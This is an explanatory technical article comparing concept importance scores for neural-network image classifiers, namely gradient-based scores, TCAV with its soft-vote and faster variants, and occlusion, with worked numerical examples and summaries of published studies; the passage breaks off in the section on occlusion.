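# Choosing an importance score for concept explanations: gradient, occlusion and Sobol scores compared

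## What a concept importance score is

A concept importance score is a number that measures how much a neural network's output depends on one recognisable property of the input, as the network represents it internally. An image classifier that labels a photograph "lemon" first turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the label from them. A concept explanation splits the activations into a small number of parts that a person can name, such as peel texture or green leaves, and gives each part a score. Most people who read such an explanation look mainly at the scores, for example to conclude that the peel texture led to the label "lemon", so the scoring method matters a good deal.

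There are several ways to compute an importance score. A gradient score is based on the derivative of the output with respect to the concept. An occlusion score measures how much the output changes when the concept is removed. A Sobol index measures the share of the output's variation that involves the concept, estimated by applying many random masks to all the concepts. The three methods can rank the same concepts differently, even on the same network.

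Concept importance scores identify which concepts most influenced a model's decision. In an example from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), an image classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". A heatmap could show which pixels mattered, but not what the network had found there. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear when they shovel snow.

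### Cutting the network and finding the concepts

Every method first splits the network f in two at a chosen layer. The encoder h maps the input x to a vector of p activations, a = h(x), and the head g maps a to the output, so f(x) = g(h(x)). In ResNet50, an image classifier that much of this literature uses, p is 2,048 at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. A logit is the network's raw score for a class, before the softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. *CRAFT* swaps the letters g and h.

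A concept is a direction in this p-dimensional space, and there are two ways to get one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learn the direction from examples. For "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the encoder, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept's direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

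The other way needs no labelled examples. The analyst runs n images, usually all of one class, through the encoder, stacks their activations into an n × p matrix A, and looks for two smaller matrices U and V such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The k columns of V are the concept directions, where k is much smaller than p. V is called the concept dictionary, and some papers write it as W. Each row of U holds the concept coefficients u of one image, which measure how strongly each concept is present in it. The activation of a single image is therefore a ≈ uVᵀ, a weighted sum of the k concept directions. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) tried values of k from 5 to 50 in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*.

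*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual extraction methods all minimise the same reconstruction error, the squared distance between A and UVᵀ, and differ only in their constraints on U and V. K-means clustering assigns each activation vector exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster, so it cannot describe a mixture. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. It reconstructs best, but it can miss a concept that hardly varies, such as the dog's head in a class where every picture has one. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can only add to one another, and the directions it finds tend to look like parts of things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network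 trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few concepts in a large dictionary. With any of these methods, the dictionary stays fixed once it has been found. Under NMF, the coefficients for a new image come from a least-squares fit that allows only non-negative values.

The reconstruction uVᵀ only approximates the activations a. On the penultimate layer of ResNet50, for ten ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, so the concepts leave out a good part of the activations. Accuracy falls less than those errors suggest. Zhang and colleagues reported a loss of 2 to 5 per cent when the classifier works from PCA or NMF reconstructions with 30 or more concepts. Still, a score computed from the reconstruction describes g(uVᵀ), not exactly g(a). If the residual a − uVᵀ contributes to the decision, the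 score doesn't assign that contribution to any concept.

### Why a concept in the dictionary may not matter

Concept extraction reconstructs a network's activations without considering its output. A photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn produces activations that encode grass as well as dog, so a factorisation that tries to reconstruct them all is likely to include a grass concept. Fel and colleagues use this case to show that the network may not need the grass to classify the dog. An analyst who already suspects the network of relying on backgrounds will be tempted to treat the presence of "grass" in the dictionary as confirmation.

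Counting how often a concept appears does not measure its importance either. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) extracted concepts from Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. Asphalt is visible in almost every photograph of a police van, yet it ranked as unimportant for that class. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked as the most important concept, ahead of the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. Both concepts are nearly always present, but the network seems to rely on jerseys and make little use of asphalt, although these rankings themselves depend on one particular score. Telling such cases apart requires measuring how each concept affects the output.

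With the dictionary V and the head g fixed, the output y = g(uVᵀ) depends only on the k coefficients in u. An importance score is a rule φ that takes u and returns k numbers, φ₁(u) to φₖ(u), one for each concept, with larger numbers for more important concepts. The rules differ in how they vary u. A gradient uses an infinitesimal change in one coefficient, occlusion sets one coefficient to a fixed value, and Sobol indices use random changes in all of them.

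A direction trained from examples fits this scheme less well because it comes without a coefficient. The analyst can still differentiate the output along the direction, starting from a itself. But to remove "striped" from an image, they must first decide how much of the activation counts as "striped".

### Four settings every score needs

The rule alone does not determine the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that score the features of an input, such as pixels or words, and its central claim is that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The survey leaves out concept methods, but the claim also applies to them, because they use the same rules on coefficients instead of pixels. An analyst scoring concepts has at least four decisions to make.

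The head of a classifier returns many numbers, and an importance score has to be computed from one of them or some combination. Kim and colleagues use the logit of the class, and Zhang and colleagues remove any final softmax to work with raw scores. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concept explanations for language models, uses the softmax probabilities. This choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with logits 10 and 2, and removing a concept lowers the first logit to 6. The concept's importance score is 4 in logits but under 0.02 in probability, because the network is almost certain of the first class both before and after the removal. If the logits were 4 and 2 to begin with, the same drop of 4 would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

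The output being explained can also be the difference between two logits. If a fur concept adds 5 to both the "red fox" and "kit fox" logits, it is very important for the "red fox" logit but has no effect on the difference. Fel and colleagues also mention an output that doesn't belong to a class, the cosine similarity between an image and a sentence.

A dictionary belongs to the layer it came from, so moving to another layer changes both the concepts and the head. Early layers represent edges and textures, while late layers represent objects and their parts. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a fairly late layer of Inception-V3 as a compromise between the two. In later layers, distinct concepts can blend into one, as Fel and colleagues describe in *CRAFT*, and the analyst then has to factorise again at an earlier layer to separate them. However, the penultimate layer is convenient because the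 head there is linear, so the concepts' contributions add up and many disagreements between scores disappear.

The **baseline** is the value a coefficient takes when the concept is treated as removed. For input features, Sarpong and Commey list zero, the average over the data, a value drawn from the training set, and purpose-made references such as a blurred image. Concept methods nearly always use zero. This is a natural choice for NMF, where a coefficient of zero means that the concept is absent. For PCA on centred data, zero means an average amount of the concept rather than its absence. A plain derivative has no baseline, but occlusion needs one, and the choice can change how it ranks the concepts.

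**Local or global.** A local score concerns one input, as with the astronaut and the shovel. A global score covers many inputs, and Toker and colleagues define it over the entire data distribution. Most work on image concepts uses "global" more narrowly, for the images of one class. Kim and colleagues take all images that carry the class label, while Fel and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, take the images that the model assigns to the class, because the explanation should be about the model rather than how people labelled the data. An orange that the network calls a lemon is only in the second set for the lemon class, so a concept that mainly causes false positives could look much more important there.

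### From single images to a whole class

Any local score can be made global by computing φ(u) for every image in the set and summarising the values, most obviously with their mean. Zhang and colleagues average their derivative over images and also over positions within each image, because they factorise each position of the layer's feature map separately. Positive and negative values cancel in a mean, so a concept that strongly raises the output in some cases and strongly lowers it in others can score near zero. The mean absolute value prevents this but loses the direction of the effect.

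Kim and colleagues define their TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) as the share of the class's images for which the derivative along the concept direction is positive. The score is an easy-to-read number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't reflect the size of the derivative. A concept that only slightly raises the model's output for the class on every image still scores 1. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take magnitude into account.

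Fel and colleagues proposed two summaries that keep more of the structure. For each image, they note which concept has the highest local score. A concept's *prevalence* is how often it ranks first across the class, and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images where it ranks first. For the class "espresso", the most prevalent concept was the coffee in the cup. Others that ranked first included foam and bubbles, latte art and the handle of the cup. For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90 per cent of the images. A concept they describe as a pile of round, yellow objects ranked first in far fewer, and the network was right on only 40 per cent of those.

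Prevalence and reliability are separate properties, and a global ranking that merges them would lose the second finding. Reliability is the accuracy on a group of images, and those images may be hard for reasons unrelated to the concept that defines the group. A prevalent concept can also contribute to errors, as when the same peel texture led the network to classify an orange as a lemon. Both numbers depend on the underlying local score, here integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from the baseline to the input.

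An invented example shows how far apart the summaries can be. A class contains ten photographs of fire engines, scored for three concepts. Red paint has a local score of +0.5 in every photograph. A raised ladder scores +6 in two photographs and 0 in the rest. The street background scores +3 in five photographs and −3 in the other five, which include the two with the ladder.

| Concept | Mean | Mean absolute value | Share positive | Prevalence |
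|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red paint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 30% |
| Raised ladder | 1.2 | 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
| Street background | 0 | 3 | 50% | 50% |

The four columns give four different orders, although the network, the concepts and the local scores are the same in each. The ladder is first by the mean, the background by the mean absolute value and by prevalence, and the paint by the share of positive values. The example is contrived. In particular, the background's score could not change sign under a linear head with non-negative coefficients, since each concept could then only raise or only lower a given logit. But even without a sign change, a rare, strong concept like the ladder can rank above a common, weak one like the paint by the mean and below it by the share of positive values.

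Fel and colleagues list the method of Zhang and colleagues among those that use TCAV for importance. Both methods use the same derivative, but Zhang and colleagues average it, while TCAV counts its signs. Two published rankings could therefore conflict only because they summarize the derivative differently.

### How the scores developed

TCAV (2018) was the first concept importance score, and it needed a person to choose each concept and supply the pictures. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) automated this step in 2019. Ghorbani and colleagues cut the images of a class into segments, clustered the segments by their activations, and ranked the clusters by TCAV score, noting that any other importance score could be used instead. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation in ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), but kept the derivative. In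 *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues replaced the derivative with total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. They argued that gradients in neural networks are noisy, and noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. A year later, in 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed a framework that treats the choice of score as a separate question. If y = g(uVᵀ) is treated as a function of k inputs, any method that scores the pixels of an image can score concepts instead. They derived seven new concept scores this way, including occlusion and integrated gradients. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), uses the same division into an extraction phase and an importance phase. The older scores are still in use. *FastCAV* (2025), which computes concept directions more quickly, tests them by using them in TCAV and ACE. Extraction methods have changed faster than scores. Klotz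 (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describes a growing use of sparse autoencoders to find concepts in vision models, though evaluation still relies largely on proxy metrics and on looking at examples.

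## Gradient scores

Every gradient score uses the derivative ∂y/∂uᵢ, which measures how fast the output y = g(uVᵀ) rises when the coefficient of concept i grows and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the head gives this derivative for all k concepts, so the plain gradient takes very little compute. The scores differ in how they use the derivative.

### The formulas and the questions they answer

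The plain gradient takes the derivative itself as the score:

φᵢ(u) = ∂y/∂uᵢ = ∇g(uVᵀ) · vᵢ

The second equality follows from the chain rule. Raising uᵢ moves the activation along the concept direction vᵢ, so the score is the head's gradient projected onto that direction. For a direction trained from examples, the analyst computes the same projection at the image's actual activation a, S(x) = ∇g(a) · v, known as the sensitivity. Both scores measure only how a very small increase in the concept would change the output for one input.

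The TCAV score keeps only the sign of the sensitivity and counts:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of images in the class)

Analysts usually read 0.5 as no consistent effect, and a lower score as evidence that the concept counts against the class.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the amount of the concept present:

φᵢ(u) = uᵢ · ∂y/∂uᵢ

The product of the gradient and uᵢ estimates how much the concept currently contributes to the output, assuming the head is linear between the current value of uᵢ and zero. Attribution patching, a technique for scoring thousands of concepts quickly, relies on the same linear estimate.

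Integrated Gradients drops that assumption. It moves all the coefficients together from a baseline u′, usually zero, to their actual values u, and averages the derivative on the way:

φᵢ(u) = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g((u′ + t(u − u′))Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ dt

The scores add up to the change in output, Σφᵢ(u) = g(uVᵀ) − g(u′Vᵀ). This is because the output changes at the rate Σ(uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∂y/∂uᵢ at each point t on the path, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change. If the logit is −1 at the baseline and 9 for the image, the scores add up to 10. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points, and comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output is a way to check whether there are enough points. In the formula printed by Fel and colleagues, the path runs between u − u′ and u′, which matches the path above only when the baseline is zero.

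Gradient times input has no such sum property. For example, if y = u₁u₂ and both coefficients are 1, each derivative is 1, so gradient times input gives each concept a score of 1. These scores total 2, but the output is only 1 above its value at zero. Integrated Gradients gives each concept ½, which sums to the correct total, but the sum property doesn't guarantee that each share is right. The even split comes from the straight path, and a path that raised u₁ first and then u₂ would give all the credit to u₂.

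The last two scores add random noise δ to the coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over the noise, and VarGrad takes its variance:

SmoothGrad: φᵢ(u) = E[∂g((u + δ)Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ]

VarGrad: φᵢ(u) = Var[∂g((u + δ)Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ]

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a neighbourhood of the input instead of taking it at a single point. VarGrad measures how much the concept's effect varies within that neighbourhood. This is an odd measure of importance, since a concept with a large but constant effect scores zero. The noise that both methods add can also make some NMF coefficients negative, which the factorisation never allows.

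### Saturation

Suppose a "lemon" logit y depends only on u, the amount of peel texture, with y = 5 · min(u, 2). The logit rises by 5 for each unit of peel texture up to two units, then stays at 10. In a close-up photograph with u = 4, a small change in u doesn't change the logit, so the plain gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 4 × 0 = 0. But removing the peel texture entirely would lower the logit from 10 to 0.

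Integrated Gradients handles this case correctly. The derivative is 5 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 2.5, and 4 × 2.5 = 10. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with σ = 1 the noise takes u below 2 only about 2 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 0.11. A photograph with a quarter as much peel, u = 1, would have a plain gradient of 5, so the peel would get a higher score in the photograph with less of it.

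The effect on TCAV is worse, because TCAV counts only positive derivatives, which excludes those that are exactly zero. If 80 of 100 lemon photographs have more than two units of peel, those 80 are not counted and the concept's TCAV score is 0.2. A reader would conclude that peel texture makes "lemon" less likely. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists among TCAV's limitations that negative and zero sensitivities both add zero to the count.

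Explaining a probability instead of a logit adds another source of saturation. In a two-class network, the derivative of the probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0003 with logits of 10 and 2 but 0.105 with logits of 4 and 2. Differentiating the logit avoids this, but units inside the head may still be saturated, either at their ceiling or switched off.

### Scale and absent concepts

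The plain gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. A factorisation fixes only the product of a coefficient and its direction. If the analyst makes vᵢ ten times longer and divides uᵢ by ten, the reconstruction uVᵀ stays the same, but the derivative with respect to uᵢ becomes ten times larger. A concept with a coefficient of 2 and a derivative of 3 then has a coefficient of 0.2 and a derivative of 30, and may move to the top of the ranking although the network has not changed.

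Gradient times input gives 6 before and after the rescaling. Integrated Gradients is also unchanged if the baseline is rescaled too, and TCAV is unchanged because a positive factor cannot change the sign of a gradient. SmoothGrad is affected in two ways. When vᵢ is ten times longer, the gradient is ten times larger, and noise of a given σ moves the activation ten times as far along vᵢ. The usual fix is to give all the directions unit length before comparing gradients. This makes the comparison reproducible, but unit length is still a convention, and an analyst who instead scaled the coefficients to have equal spread across the data could get a different order.

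A concept can have a large gradient without being in the image. If a ladder would raise the "fire engine" logit, then in a photograph of a fire engine with no ladder, the derivative for the ladder concept at u = 0 is large. This correctly describes the effect of adding a little of the concept, but it is wrong as a reason for this classification, because the ladder contributed nothing. Gradient times input gives the missing ladder a score of zero, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Neither correction works as intended for PCA on centred data, where a zero coefficient means an average amount of the concept rather than none.

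TCAV cannot make the correction because its directions have no coefficients. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which over 99 per cent of the blond people wear no necktie. The necktie concept got TCAV scores near 1 for the non-blond class, which is good evidence that the networks had learned to associate neckties with non-blond hair. But the score is calculated over all the non-blond test images, including those without a tie, so it does not measure how many of those classifications depended on a tie.

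### Noise far from the output

*CRAFT* abandons gradients mainly because they are noisy. At an early layer, the derivative is a product of the derivatives of all the later layers. A ReLU unit, the most common kind in image classifiers, passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero, so it multiplies the derivative by 1 or by 0. A slight change to the image switches some units on or off. With more layers between the concept and the output, more units can switch, so two almost identical photographs can have quite different gradients.

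The direct evidence for this argument is limited. Fel and colleagues tested eight importance scores at four depths of a ResNet50 by removing or adding concepts and checking whether the output changed as the scores predicted. On average, the scores did better closer to the output. However, that average includes scores that use no gradients, and the concept dictionaries were also better near the output, so the trend doesn't show the effect of gradient noise alone. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients should be less affected by this noise than the plain gradient, because both average gradients over many points.

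### How precisely TCAV knows its direction

TCAV has a second source of noise. The concept direction is an estimate from a sample of images, and a different sample gives a different direction. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. *FastCAV* replaces the fitting with a subtraction:

v ∝ (mean activation of the concept images) − (mean activation of all the images, concept and random)

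If both groups have normally distributed activations, with the same spread in every direction and equal numbers of images, this subtraction gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method. An SVM gives the Fisher solution for its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary, and in spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions most examples are support vectors. Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions, but subtraction and the SVM still give similar directions. For ResNet50, the average cosine similarity between them was 0.84 (1 would mean identical directions), and subtraction took 1.1 seconds against 135 for the SVM. Across the models tested, subtraction was 46 times faster on average.

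Subtraction also gives more consistent directions than the SVM. When the researchers redrew the random images 30 times, the ResNet50 directions from subtraction had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, against 0.40 for the SVM. The concept images stayed the same, so these figures don't include the variation that a different set of striped pictures would cause. The researchers recommend at least 60 examples per concept.

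PatternCAV is the mean of the concept images minus the mean of the random images. Schnoor and colleagues show that this difference is a positive multiple of the FastCAV direction. SignalCAV, which Aslam and colleagues use, reduces to the same difference when the labels are binary. TCAV uses only the sign of each directional derivative, so all three give the same score from the same images.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how the direction's variance changes as the number N of random images grows and the concept images stay fixed. This setup is realistic because labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are easy to get. For a direction fitted by logistic regression, they assume that the estimate approaches a fixed limit as N grows, and prove that its variance, summed over all coordinates, then falls as 1/N. The sensitivity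 S(x) is linear in the direction, so its variance falls at the same rate.

Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 directions at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, on images, census records, film reviews and image-text models. The variance of the directions fell roughly as 1/N in every setting, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same. They attribute this largely to borderline points, which are images whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Even when the direction is very precise, a tiny error in it can flip the sign of such an image's sensitivity, and because all the images share one direction, many of them can flip together. They say a practitioner may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

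### Why more data may not settle a sign

Schnoor and colleagues put this into a simple model. For a fixed image, let the sensitivity be normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N now counts all the images used to estimate the direction and σ is the noise that a single one contributes. The probability that a run gives a positive sign is then p = Φ(√N · μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The sign itself is either 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p). The formula gives these probabilities of a positive sign:

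| True sensitivity | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 2,500 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly neutral, μ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weakly positive, μ = 0.02σ | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Clearly positive, μ = 0.2σ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the exactly neutral concept remains equally likely to get either sign however much data is used. Its score has a variance of ¼, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. More data does help with weak concepts, but slowly, so the introduction to *α-TCAV* slightly overstates the problem when it says that more data does not help. With a few hundred images, already a lot for a typical TCAV analysis, the weak concept in the table still gets the wrong sign a third of the time.

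The standard remedy, from Kim and colleagues, is to divide the images into s batches, train a direction on each, and average the s TCAV scores. A t-test then checks whether the average differs from chance. A significant result means that the concept's effect has a consistent sign, though the effect may be tiny. Wenkmann and Garreau support this procedure. If the variance of a single score hardly depends on N, there is little point in larger batches, while averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. They therefore advise using all the images in one estimate to get a stable direction, but many runs with modest samples to get a stable TCAV score.

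But splitting also makes each sign less reliable, because each direction now uses only N/s images, and this moves the expected score towards 0.5. For the weakly positive concept with 10,000 images, one direction gives an expected score of 0.98 for the image, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ten directions of 1,000 images each give an expected score of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Splitting therefore makes this concept look much more doubtful and adds almost no stability. For an exactly neutral concept, splitting is a clear improvement, since it lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.16 and leaves the expected score at 0.5.

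### Soft votes: α-TCAV

α-TCAV removes the jump at zero. In place of a vote of 0 or 1, each image contributes Φ(αS(x)), a smooth curve that is close to 0 for strongly negative sensitivities, ½ at zero and close to 1 for strongly positive ones. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α brings back ordinary TCAV, and an α near zero gives every concept ½.

Schnoor and colleagues choose α by measuring each sensitivity against its own uncertainty. Let τ be the standard deviation of S(x) over repeated estimates of the direction. The class score is the average of Φ(κ · S(x)/τ) over the images. They single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior opinion. A sensitivity a tenth of a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.54, and one three standard deviations above zero counts as 0.999.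 With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average over s batches but needs only one direction. Its variance is never larger than that of the average, and is about a third smaller for a neutral concept.

We can find τ without training many directions. For the difference-of-means direction, the paper's covariance formula gives τ² as the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the concept images' activations, projected onto the image's gradient, divided by the number of concept images. The second is the same quantity for the random images. The variance guarantee assumes the true covariance, so it will hold only approximately with small samples.

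These settings reduce the noise for a neutral concept but don't eliminate it. If μ = 0, then S(x)/τ follows a standard normal distribution whatever the sample size, and with κ = 1 the vote is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for ordinary TCAV, so one run might still give 0.2 and another 0.8. A calibrated probability should vary this way when there is no effect, but it means that neutral concepts won't settle at 0.5.

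The experiments used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with labelled attributes. The researchers kept a ResNet-18 fixed, trained a nonlinear head on it, and scored ten attributes for ten species, with 40, 160 or 400 images per direction and 250 fresh draws in each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable. The version with κ = 1/√(s − 1) was the least variable and closely followed the average over five batches, as the theory predicts. The variance of every score fell as N grew, though more slowly than 1/N, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau found that it plateaued in most of their settings. The results presumably differ because fewer of the bird attributes were close to neutral.

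Two other results matter more for ranking concepts. First, the soft votes hardly changed the order of the concepts, and the rank correlation between each smoothed score and its ordinary counterpart was close to 1. Second, the choice of example images had a considerable effect. A direction computed from all birds with an attribute against all birds without it partly captures which species tend to have the attribute, and smoothing the score does not correct this. When the researchers instead compared birds within each species and averaged the differences, the share of images with a positive sensitivity could change a lot.

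The two papers give different advice on splitting the sample largely because they use different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau want to stabilise a count of signs, and splitting does this for concepts near neutral. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a soft vote. Under their model, this gives the same expected score as splitting, with no more variance, and requires training only one direction. An analyst who can change the scoring code should therefore use the whole sample to train one direction. Someone who has to report the standard TCAV score is still better off averaging several runs when a concept may be neutral, although the average understates clear effects.

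### Whether the layers agree

A TCAV score also depends on the layer. At the penultimate layer the head is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score for any one direction can only be 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues use this to reduce computation. If earlier layers give about the same scores, a single dot product between the concept direction and the class's weights can replace a backward pass for every image. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the TCAV scores at the two layers. When the penultimate scores are all 0 or 1, an earlier layer that gave an uninformative 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of 0.5.

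They tested 50 pairs of class and concept across three image classifiers and one text classifier. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one, but the exceptions are large. For ResNet50, the skin-lesion and ImageNet results were as follows:

| Steps before the penultimate layer | Skin lesions, difference of means | Skin lesions, SVM | ImageNet, difference of means | ImageNet, SVM |
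|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

On skin lesions the penultimate layer is a good stand-in, at least with the difference of means. On ImageNet it is worse than the uninformative 0.5 from the fourth step back, although that test covered only one concept, stripes, for a few animal classes. DenseNet121's results on the celebrity photographs were erratic, with an agreement of 0.20 one layer back and 1.00 two layers back. The time saved was 13 to 32 per cent, which seems a small gain for scores that can no longer separate two concepts that both get a 1. The dot product keeps the size of the effect, and with directions of unit length it would be a more useful score than its sign.

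Aslam and colleagues also attribute most of TCAV's run-to-run variation to the SVM. Over 30 runs on skin lesions with ResNet50, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.27 with the SVM and 0.11 with the difference of means, which also varied less in most of their other comparisons. The SVM can only be part of the explanation, because Wenkmann and Garreau found the plateau with several kinds of direction, including the difference of means. A steadier direction makes a concept with a clear effect less likely to change sign by chance, but it cannot give a neutral concept a consistent sign.

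*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2025) examined the concept directions themselves. According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary, a concept's direction is inconsistent from layer to layer, overlaps with the directions of related concepts, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. The analyst can therefore report scores for several layers instead of only the most convenient one, and can compute the cosine similarity between the directions of concepts that are likely to appear together before calling either concept important. For concepts that tend to appear in one place, such as sky, it makes sense to train on images that show them elsewhere too. With *FastCAV* each extra direction takes a few seconds, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to skip these checks.

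An example from the same paper shows why such checks are worthwhile. In the later layers of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, "striped" had a higher TCAV score than "zigzagged" for the class "ladybug", with both kinds of direction, even though ladybugs have no stripes. The researchers suspect that the blades of grass in many of the photographs explain the result, which neither a larger sample nor a smoother vote would have revealed.

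## Occlusion scores

An occlusion score is the drop in output when the analyst sets one concept to its baseline and leaves all the others alone:

φᵢ(u) = g(uVᵀ) − g(u₍ᵢ₎Vᵀ)

Here u₍ᵢ₎ is u with coefficient i replaced by the baseline u′ᵢ. Fel and colleagues used a baseline of zero in all their experiments.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image through the encoder and fit its coefficients u.
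2. Rebuild the activation as uVᵀ, run the head on it and record the output.
3. Set one coefficient to its baseline, rebuild the activation and run the head again.
4. Subtract the new output from the recorded one.
5. Restore the coefficient and go on to the next concept.

With k concepts, this takes k + 1 passes through the head but only one through the encoder. Suppose the "lemon" logit is 9 in step 2, falls to 3 without peel texture, and rises to 10 without the wooden table. Peel texture then scores 6 and the table scores −1.

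The recorded output has to come from the reconstruction uVᵀ, not from the actual activation a. If g(a) were 11 in this example, subtracting the occluded outputs from it would add 2 to every score, even for a concept absent from the image. With a zero baseline, the analyst can also subtract uᵢvᵢ from a itself and compare the resulting output with g(a). Both activations then include the residual, so the score measures the change from the network's real output.

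### From image patches to concepts

Occlusion was first applied to patches of pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel affected the classification most.

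According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues changed the baseline in 2014, replacing the grey square with random pixel values.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classified 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. Occlusion sets features to zero, measures the prediction, and removes features one at a time. Prediction Difference Analysis differs from occlusion only in how it removes features, and CXPlain differs only in measuring the model's loss instead of its prediction. Options for the three choices can be combined freely, and the researchers did this to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

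Fel and colleagues applied occlusion to concepts by masking coefficients instead of pixels. Each coefficient stands for one property, whereas a grey square hides everything in one place, perhaps some peel and the leaf next to it. But problems with the baseline are harder to notice when masking concepts. An activation with a concept missing is a list of numbers, so people can't judge how odd it is by looking, as they can with a partly covered photograph.

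### What occlusion does well

The score's sign separates concepts that support the output from those that count against it. The score is also in the same units as the output. For example, if "lemon" leads "orange" by 4 logits, and removing peel texture lowers "lemon" by 6 and leaves "orange" unchanged, the label will change.

Occlusion needs no gradients, so it works on a head that the analyst can run but not differentiate, and it avoids the gradient noise that worried Fel and colleagues in *CRAFT*. It also handles saturation of a single concept, giving a score of 10 for the close-up lemon photograph whose plain gradient was 0. Rescaling a concept direction leaves the score unchanged if the analyst rescales the baseline with it.

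An occlusion score is also easy to check because it is the result of an experiment. Anyone with the same network, dictionary and baseline can set the coefficient to its baseline value, run the head and get the same number. With a fixed baseline, the scoring involves no random sampling. An integrated gradient is just as reproducible, but no single intervention on the network produces it.

### Redundant concepts and joint effects

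One-at-a-time removal is unreliable when the effect of one concept depends on another. Suppose the factorisation splits the lemon's peel into two concepts, yellow colour and dimpled surface, with 2 units of each, and the logit is 5 · min(u₁ + u₂, 2). Removing either concept leaves 2 units, which keeps the logit at 10, so both concepts score 0. Removing both reduces the logit to 0. In a dictionary with a single peel concept, that concept would score 10, so a larger dictionary can make important evidence look unimportant.

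Occlusion has the opposite problem with concepts that only work together, because it counts their joint effect more than once. Suppose the "zebra" logit is 8 · min(u₁, u₂), where u₁ is the amount of stripes and u₂ the amount of horse-shaped body, and both are 1. Removing either concept takes the logit from 8 to 0, so each scores 8 and the scores add up to 16, twice the logit.

Covert and colleagues also describe the reverse procedure, which starts with every feature removed and adds one. It makes the opposite mistakes:

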